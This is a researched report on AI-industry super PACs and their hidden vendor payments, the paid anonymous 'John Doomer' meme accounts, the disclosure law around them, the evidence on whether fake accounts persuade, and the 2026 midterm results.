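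The FEC has refused to let committees use a vendor merely to hide who is getting the money. Campaign Legal Center (2026) gives the example of Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in Louisiana in 1996. His campaign hired a phone bank from a firm connected to David Duke, the white supremacist. To keep the firm's name out of its reports, the campaign paid through its media company, which had nothing to do with the calls. The commission treated this as a knowing and wilful violation. In a later case, Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a consulting firm to pay an Iowa state senator for his support.

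If a super PAC had chosen Memelord and used an agency only to pass on the money, it should have named Memelord in its filings. If the agency had found and supervised Memelord as part of a wider contract, the super PAC could lawfully have named only the agency. An outsider who sees only the agency named can't tell from the filings which of these happened.

Build American AI has to reveal less. Koltai is broadly right that 501(c)(4) groups don't have to disclose their donors or disbursements, but they do report independent expenditures to the FEC and file an annual tax return that anyone can inspect. The return shows the best-paid contractors, total spending and grants to other organisations, but it arrives late. If Build American AI uses the calendar year, its 2026 return is due in May 2027, or in November with an extension. Since 2020 such groups haven't had to give their donors' names even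 to the tax authorities, although they must keep them on file.

### The Delaware companies

On 5 May 2026 Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC against Think Big and American Mission, the network's two party-facing super PACs. Think Big had spent $6.7m by then, including $6.5m paid to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission had spent $4.4m, including more than $4.1m paid to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC.

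Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, and both give a mail centre in Nevada as their address. Neither has a website or any known client outside the network. Yet together they supposedly provided polling, research, television and digital advertising, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting. American Mission's payments to Summit Ridge also included banking fees.

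The complaint argues that no real start-up could do all this within weeks, so the companies must be passing the money to established firms. If so, the companies aren't dealing with the super PACs at arm's length, and the super PACs should have named the firms that did the work. The complaint names Josh Vlasto as a respondent in his official capacity, because he is Think Big's treasurer as well as one of Leading the Future's two leaders.

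The sums have since grown to about three times the amount in the complaint. By late October, the network had routed more than $30m through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Sledge's investigation for the Intercept, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future did not respond to the Intercept. The two super PACs deny wrongdoing, according to Birnbaum's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

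The circumstantial evidence is strong, especially the shared registration date and the lack of other clients. But the complaint doesn't identify any hidden supplier, and Campaign Legal Center had no access to the companies' books. The complaint also appears to count Andreessen Horowitz's gifts twice, though that would not affect the argument about the vendors, which relies on the super PACs' own reports.

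The law is also less settled than the complaint suggests. In 2022, three Republican commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint about MAGA PAC. In their view, a committee must name a subcontractor only if the company in between is "merely a conduit". Campaign Legal Center disagrees and describes a continuing court case about the issue. Under the commissioners' view, the super PACs might win by showing that Lantern and Summit Ridge did some real work, such as choosing and managing the other firms. If Lantern and Summit Ridge only forwarded money, the super PACs would probably lose under either view.

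There may be ordinary commercial reasons to hide vendors. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that political firms might not want to be seen opposing AI regulation. They may also not want to be seen working for a bipartisan network, because politicians press them to serve only one party. These reasons are understandable, but the law makes no exception for them. Outsiders also need vendors' names to check whether a super PAC and a candidate are illegally coordinating through a firm that works for both.

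No public evidence shows that Lantern or Summit Ridge paid for the meme accounts. But if the complaint is right, even the super PACs' unusually detailed public records don't show whom the network hires.

### A regulator that could not act

Campaign Legal Center sent its complaint to the FEC, which had no power to investigate it because it lacked a quorum. The commission has six seats and needs four members for a quorum. It hasn't had four since 1 May 2025, according to a court notice in which the FEC (2026) explained why it couldn't authorise a defence to a lawsuit. Its staff still publish reports and flag missing data. But the commission can't issue rules or enforce the law without a quorum, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Justice Department can still bring criminal cases.

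*FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that more than 300 enforcement matters were waiting at the FEC by December 2026. The Senate was due to vote on 7 December on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, who would bring the commission to four members. A Senate committee had advanced them on a party-line vote the week before, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026).

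Even if this were confirmed, a penalty would not be likely. The FEC needs four votes to find that a violation may have occurred, so the two Democrats and both new Republicans would have to agree. Some Republican commissioners have already taken the narrower view of vendor reporting. About a third of the waiting cases are close to the five-year limit for civil penalties, so the commission has a good reason to take those first. Payments from spring 2026 will stay within the limit until 2031.

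### Consumer protection and state law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising. It tells influencers to "make it obvious" when they have a financial or personal connection to a brand. If Build American AI's influencers had taken money to recommend a particular chatbot, this guidance would clearly have applied.

FTC rules almost certainly don't apply to the meme accounts, because the commission regulates commerce and "John Doomer" wasn't selling anything. The commission also has little authority over genuine nonprofits, though a for-profit contractor like Memelord doesn't have that protection. It's hard to justify treating the whole campaign as marketing just because several of its donors make money from AI and would gain if the public trusted it more. Companies nearly always have money at stake when they lobby, and if that were enough to turn political speech into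 advertising, the FTC would have to police most arguments about regulation.

States can set stricter rules for their own elections. In Texas in 2023, the firm Influenceable recruited conservative influencers who defended Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, during his impeachment. One message offered $50 for sharing a post from Paxton's account. Legal experts told The Texas Tribune that the company's methods didn't appear to break campaign finance or advertising rules. Roger Borgelt, an Austin election lawyer, said that people who weren't advocating for or against a candidate or proposition "pretty much fall outside" most of those rules.

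The Texas Ethics Commission responded in 2024 with a rule requiring people paid to post political advertising to disclose the payment. Since the same year, California has required paid posts for or against state candidates and ballot measures to include a statement that a committee paid the author. These rules directly address the gap in federal law because they apply to the person paid to post, whether or not the platform is also paid.

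They still wouldn't have covered most of the accounts' known posts. A general joke about doomers doesn't support or oppose anyone on a ballot. Federal campaign finance law generally overrides state law for posts about congressional candidates, so a Texas rule would have done little about the toaster meme.

### X's rules

X allows pseudonyms. Since April 2025 it has required parody accounts to start their names with a word such as "parody" or "fake" and to avoid using their target's profile picture. This rule covers accounts that portray another person or organisation. It may not have applied to "John Doomer", which portrayed a type of person, and "Doomers are dumb" didn't pretend to be anyone.

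The network's claim that the accounts were satire would be easier to accept if the vendor had added the label anyway. The label would have been free to add and would not have revealed the client's name.

X's ban on using fake identities to deceive people fits better. Whether "John Doomer" broke it depends, like the satire defence, on whether the vendor meant readers to believe he was a real person. X also restricts using several accounts to artificially increase engagement, which would matter if the vendor had used one account to boost the other, but nobody has published evidence that it did. The rifle post might have violated X's rules against threats, but it was vague enough that a moderator could reasonably have left it up.

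X can suspend an account for breaking its platform rules even if the account has broken no law, but it doesn't have to act against accounts that plainly break those rules.

### Has anyone taken action over the accounts?

No legal complaint, official inquiry or action by X specifically over the two accounts has become public. Campaign Legal Center filed its complaint four weeks before Lorenz and Johnston's report, and that complaint concerns the super PACs' vendors. The Tech Oversight Project responded politically in June, when it wanted candidates to explain why they accepted the network's support.

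Complaints may have been filed, or accounts restricted, without the public knowing. The FEC keeps complaints confidential while they are open, so outsiders usually hear of one only if whoever filed it announces it. Complaints to the tax authorities about a nonprofit are also secret, and X doesn't announce every account it restricts. Still, an advocacy group that had found a good legal argument against the accounts would probably have publicised it.

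### Should paid accounts be allowed to stay anonymous?

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre of Westerville, Ohio, handed out leaflets opposing a school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her $100 for leaving off her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the Ohio law by seven votes to two. Justice John Paul Stevens called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". He also noted that the Federalist Papers, which argued for ratifying the US Constitution, appeared under the name "Publius".

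Anonymity can protect people on either side of the argument about AI. An engineer who criticises an employer could lose their job, and someone who defends a new data centre in a town that hates it could lose friends. After the firebombing of Sam Altman's home and the shooting at Ron Gibson's, the industry's supporters also have reason to fear for their safety if they are named. Readers may also judge an argument more fairly if they don't know who made it.

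But McIntyre was giving her own opinion, largely at her own expense, and the court said that a state might be able to justify a more limited identification requirement. Whoever wrote the "John Doomer" posts presumably didn't believe them. The account's anonymity mainly protected a client from being associated with its own campaign, rather than protecting a frightened dissenter.

The main precedent for disclosure is *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which is better known for allowing corporations to spend unlimited sums on elections. In the same case, eight of the nine justices upheld disclaimer and disclosure rules. They reasoned that disclosure doesn't stop anyone from speaking, and that it helps voters "make informed decisions" and decide how much weight to give each speaker. Campaign Legal Center's complaint relies on this disclosure ruling, although the group wants to overturn the ruling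 that permits unlimited spending.

The court also refused to limit disclosure requirements to express advocacy, meaning ads that explicitly urge a vote for or against a candidate. It upheld disclaimers for ads promoting a film critical of Hillary Clinton, and said that even if the ads were purely commercial, the public would have an interest in knowing who was speaking about a candidate so close to an election. Congress could therefore probably require a label on paid posts that attack a named candidate shortly before an election, even if the platform received no fee.

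A rule that included every paid opinion about AI would be much harder to defend. It might cover a charity's press officer, or a cartoonist who sold a drawing to a campaign group. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities give the state the names of their major donors, because the state was collecting far more information than it needed. A narrower rule might apply only to payments above a certain amount and require disclosure of the organisation that paid, but not of its donors or the person who wrote the post.

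That would preserve most of the protection McIntyre won. A line reading "paid for by Build American AI" would have kept the meme-makers anonymous while letting readers know that the industry's allies were paying for their own fictional opponent. Disclosure law also allows some exceptions for groups in real danger. In 1982 the Supreme Court exempted the Socialist Workers Party from naming its donors and the people it paid, after the party showed a history of threats and harassment against it. Build American AI could ask for similar treatment, but it would need evidence that disclosure would put people at risk, not just embarrass them over the memes.

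## Did the accounts, or the wider campaign, change anyone's mind?

There is no good evidence that "Doomers are dumb" or "John Doomer" changed anyone's mind about AI. The wider campaign had enough money to affect opinion, but most Americans still opposed having a data centre near them, and the network's side lost the general election contest it spent the most on.

### How many people saw the posts?

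Figures for the views, likes and replies that the accounts' posts received aren't readily available, so the evidence about their audience is indirect. The Tech Oversight Project says nearly everyone who boosted the posts had ties to the super PAC, which suggests that the audience was small and already agreed with them. Johnston says many commenters took the posts as real, which suggests that some strangers saw them too. Both could be right, because a few reposts by well-connected people can put a post in front of outsiders. The campaign would be a more serious matter if it fooled many strangers than if it wasted money on posts that only its own side shared.

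When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the dangers of AI, his message got more than 100m views on X in a day. Garrison Lovely argues in Obsolete that no astroturf campaign could do this, because if it could, the AI industry "would have a much better image". He is partly joking, but the point is sensible. It is easier for a lobby to buy posts than to make strangers care about them. Coxon had also given up a job to speak out, whereas nobody knew who "John Doomer" was or what he had at stake.

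The accounts probably drew more attention after Lorenz and Johnston exposed them than before. The Tech Oversight Project led its weekly newsletter with the story, and Johnston was still making a video about it four months later. But these later audiences saw the memes as examples of a deception. Because they already knew "John Doomer" was fake, he couldn't make AI's critics look violent to them and could only make his sponsors look bad.

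### Can fake accounts persuade people?

*The Disconcerting Potential of Online Disinformation* (2021), by Thomas Zerback, Florian Töpfl and Maria Knöpfle, describes an experiment in which 2,353 people were shown pro-Russian comments, of the kind that sockpuppets post, on three issues. The comments shifted participants' opinions and made them less certain of those opinions. Warning participants beforehand helped only if the warning rebutted the particular arguments they were about to see, and the protection had disappeared two weeks later.

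But the experimenters made sure that people saw the comments, which contained arguments, whereas X users could scroll past the Down syndrome memes, which contained none.

Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) found no meaningful relationship between exposure to posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency, a troll farm, and changes in attitudes or voting in the 2016 election. They surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users and checked how many of the agency's posts could have appeared in their feeds. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans. The Russian operation was far larger than the two meme accounts, so the accounts would have needed much more persuasive posts to have a measurable effect.

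*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes another useful comparison, a network of at least 686 fake accounts on X that used language models to pose as American conservatives and worked mainly through replies. By mid-September 2024 the accounts had made more than 130,000 posts, which had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one reaction for every 23 posts. The accounts had an average of 24 followers each, most of whom seemed to be fake.

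But likes and reposts understate how many people saw the posts. The accounts only replied to other users, so those users' audiences could see the replies. A typical reply got several dozen views. At 40 views each, the whole network's replies would have had about 5m views. "John Doomer", for example, posted his rifle picture in reply to someone else's warning about AI, so people who would never have followed him may have seen it.

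Linvill and Warren of Clemson University compare the posts to yard signs, which make a candidate look popular without giving a reason to vote for them. This works better with 686 apparent supporters than with two. The network backed Frank LaRose in Ohio's Republican Senate primary and Blake Masters in a Republican House primary in Arizona, posting more than 2,800 times about the Arizona race, but both men lost. They might have done even worse without the bots, but the bots clearly didn't decide either race.

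Memes seem to attract more attention than other political pictures. In *The Meme Is the Message*, Chang, Chen and colleagues analysed 239,526 Instagram images from the months before the 2024 presidential election. The meme format was associated with 0.25 to 0.35 standard deviations more engagement, measured in likes and comments. AI-generated pictures generally got less engagement than others, but combining AI with the meme format gave a slight boost.

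Memes would probably do little for an obscure account, because follower count predicted engagement better than anything else. Much of the success also came from a few hits. Among the most prominent accounts, memes got 11,653 likes on average, but the median was 426. The results come from Instagram and may not apply to X, and popular accounts may simply post more memes.

People can also like a meme without changing their minds. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which political memes had minimal effects, even over time, and some evidence of a backlash among strong partisans. On this evidence, "Doomers are dumb" is more likely to have amused people who already agreed with it than to have persuaded anyone.

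### Can a fake extremist discredit a movement?

None of these studies tests the "John Doomer" tactic of posing as a member of a movement to make it look bad. The closest research is about activists people believe are genuine, and it suggests that the tactic could work or backfire.

Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments for *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020). Participants supported a movement less if its members used methods that were highly disruptive or harmed other people. Anyone who stages a false flag presumably hopes for this effect.

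But extremists can also make their moderate allies look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found this in two experiments with 2,772 participants (*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, 2022). The effect came from radical tactics, such as violence or destroying property, not from radical demands. By this logic, someone who saw the rifle post might have thought better of a group like Encode, which lobbies for safety laws.

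Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether readers saw "John Doomer" as typical of AI's critics or as a fringe extremist. The experiments didn't test what happens when people learn that the other side invented the extremist.

Chang and colleagues mention research by Andreas Jungherr, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Alexander Wuttke in which people strongly disapproved of campaigns that used AI to deceive, but didn't think less of the party responsible. Voters may still think less of Leading the Future, since few feel any loyalty to a super PAC.

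### The Bores race

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1m against Alex Bores in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, and Public First spent about $15m supporting him, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Sledge puts the two networks' total at $21.3m, about $2m less than those figures add up to, perhaps because the two counts cover different dates or committees. In total, outside groups spent more than $40m on the race, which made it the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

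By the day before the vote, Leading the Future had spent $23.5m on dozens of races (KERA News, 2026), roughly a third of it on opposing Bores. Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending in her newsletter Citation Needed, doubted that one junior member of Congress would have much effect on AI regulation. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), she said the super PACs were mostly "sending a message to other candidates".

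Leading the Future spent more than $8m to defeat Bores, who lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June. It is hard to tell from the result what voters thought of AI regulation, because those who wanted it could vote for either man. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) pointed out that Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centres.

Many of Bores's allies think the attacks helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash took him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". According to Bot Mutiny, Bores himself said the money had drawn attention to AI as an issue. The attacks also made him famous, and being the enemy of a super PAC funded by technology billionaires is probably an advantage in a Democratic primary in Manhattan.

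But Public First's $15m is also a good explanation for his rise. The group spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, and it did so to win support for Bores. Candidates who start in single digits also tend to gain as voters learn their names. Calvin campaigns for AI regulation, so he would naturally prefer to think that attacking supporters of regulation doesn't work.

Calvin also noted that Leading the Future didn't celebrate, and took this as a sign that the group knew it hadn't caused the defeat. Asked about the result, Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". A simpler explanation for his restraint is that celebrating would have meant welcoming another sponsor of the RAISE Act to Congress.

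The primary result is almost no evidence of whether the memes changed anyone's mind. The margin was a few thousand votes, so almost anything could be credited or blamed for it. It isn't clear that either account ever mentioned Bores, and many of their readers may have lived outside the part of Manhattan that was voting. Lorenz and Johnston exposed the accounts 20 days before the primary. "John Doomer" may have made AI's critics less popular before then, and the exposure may have made them more popular afterwards, so even a perfect measure of the accounts' total effect could have been near zero.

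### Why did the network hold back in the autumn?

The biggest spending did not come after July, although Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had suggested that month that it might. Sledge found that the two networks had spent $50.7m on the primaries, but only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future had spent $7.4m on the general election by 26 October, although its network had $34m in cash.

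Sledge attributes the retreat to public anger about data centres and the threat to jobs. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for limits on political money, told him that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

This is probably a large part of the explanation, but a network that wants allies in both parties also has a reason to avoid close general elections. Helping a Republican win a close seat angers Democrats, who might control the House the following January. A candidate in a safe seat is almost certain to win and may be grateful for a modest sum. Money also buys more influence in primaries, because in a safe district the primary effectively chooses the member of Congress.

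Still, Leading the Future had promised to oppose candidates as well as support them. If the network doesn't spend against its enemies when their seats are at risk, they have less reason to fear it. The network had enough money to do so. It eventually spent about $10m on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20m, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

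### The midterm results

Democrats won control of Congress. Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI super PACs had struggled to turn their money into victories and that opposition to data centres had shaped key races.

In South Carolina, two super PACs in Leading the Future's network spent $4.8m supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. In Sataua's race-by-race figures, neither network did consistently well.

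| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8m for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint conceded |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
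| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

The candidates' party seems to have mattered more than which AI network supported them, since most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, including Public First's candidate in Florida. Public First also can't claim much credit for the result in Nebraska, where crypto super PACs spent almost $13.5m against Ricketts's opponent, about 50 times what Public First spent. Public First nevertheless called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

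Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) argues that support for AI itself was a liability. Newsweek had rated every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. This means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If that was also around 87%, being a booster made no difference. In the Senate, Newsweek says 60% of the defeated Republicans were boosters, but only two of the five had booster scores. The percentage is correct only if it counts Graham as a third, whom Newsweek mentions because AI money backed her.

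Republicans may have had a bad year for other reasons. Vice President JD Vance blamed the war with Iran (Quarshie, 2026, *Vance blames GOP midterm loss on Iran war*). Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI issues, told Newsweek that the election was about "costs and corruption". He thought data centres mattered because voters had seen the companies building them get tax breaks while electricity bills went up. If he is right, many people voted against data centres without having an opinion on whether advanced AI is dangerous.

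### What did the public think?

A Gallup survey from May 2026, cited by Newsweek, found that seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data centre built in their own community. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. People who like AI may still not want a noisy building next door, so neither figure measures how people feel about AI itself. But both are poor results for Build American AI, which was campaigning for data centres.

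Opposition might have been even higher without the campaign. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140m on advertising against data centres, almost three times the cash that Build American AI had in August. A good test would compare opinion before and after the nonprofit's ads with opinion in similar places that didn't get them. The election results are too crude for this, but they aren't encouraging for the nonprofit's supporters. Two House Republicans whom Newsweek rates as boosters lost in Wisconsin, and a senator and a representative lost in Ohio. Both states were among the three the nonprofit had chosen for its data centre campaign.

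The industry's opponents had covert help as well. According to OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), people who were probably in China used ChatGPT to write posts against American data centres while posing as Americans. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it has an interest in this story, but it could see what these users asked ChatGPT to write. Higher bills and concerns about water are enough to explain why seven in ten people object to a data centre nearby, without foreign propaganda. It would also be a mistake to assume that people who like AI got their opinions from Build American AI.

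Most of Leading the Future's election money probably wasn't meant to change anyone's opinion of AI. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), American Mission spent about $372,000 on its "MAGA warrior" ad for Chris Gober, which didn't mention AI but helped him win a Republican congressional nomination in Texas. A voter could like the ad and vote for Gober without learning that the AI industry was involved.

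Some candidates thought the industry's money had become unpopular. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money in his campaign for the state Senate, and won in June. Axios concluded from that week's results that challenging the industry wasn't "politically toxic". According to Stan, even Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

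### Did the super PAC fail?

In an article published the day before Bores lost, Piper argued that Leading the Future had copied a strategy that couldn't work for AI. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, could frighten politicians because most voters didn't care about crypto, so a politician who gave in to the industry lost nothing. Piper called Leading the Future "a bet against AI's own importance" because voters do care about AI, and increasingly so. A politician who gives in to the AI industry may therefore lose votes, and an attack by the industry can be useful publicity.

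South Carolina fits this argument well, since Andrews made the industry's support for her opponent part of her campaign. The Bores race fits it less well because he lost, but it is a weak counterexample given the winner's record on AI.

Fairshake's own results are a bigger problem for Piper's comparison. Crypto groups helped unseat Sherrod Brown in 2024 and then spent $64m to keep him from returning to the Senate, but he won. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), about half of the $154.5m that Fairshake spent supported candidates who lost. If the strategy also failed for crypto in 2026, AI's unpopularity can't be the whole reason it failed for Leading the Future. Voters may have turned against technology money in general, or both industries may have backed too many Republicans in a Democratic year.

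Vlasto's answer after the Bores race implies that the group should be judged instead by whether it helps elect people who support a national framework. By that measure, it can count every candidate it backed who won a safe seat, though nearly all of them would have won without its money. They will still vote on AI bills, and some may remember who helped them.

White shows that a simple win rate can be misleading. A Fairshake spokesman told a newsletter that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races. By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. She says AI super PACs also won where victory was already likely, while most of the money they spent in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

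White thought the super PACs cared most about deterring other legislators from writing AI bills, which is the hardest effect to measure. Legislators who saw what happened to Bores and quietly decided not to write a bill would have no reason to tell anyone. Fiefia and Lasher weren't deterred, but their speaking up doesn't show whether others are keeping quiet. More than $8m of attacks on a state legislator probably frightened someone.

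Leading the Future has at least changed its language. At its launch it promised to fight policies that "stifle innovation", but by the following summer Vlasto was talking about "strong and smart guardrails". He still wanted a single national framework, so the group's aims may not have changed. But its leaders seem to have concluded that opposing regulation outright was a losing message.
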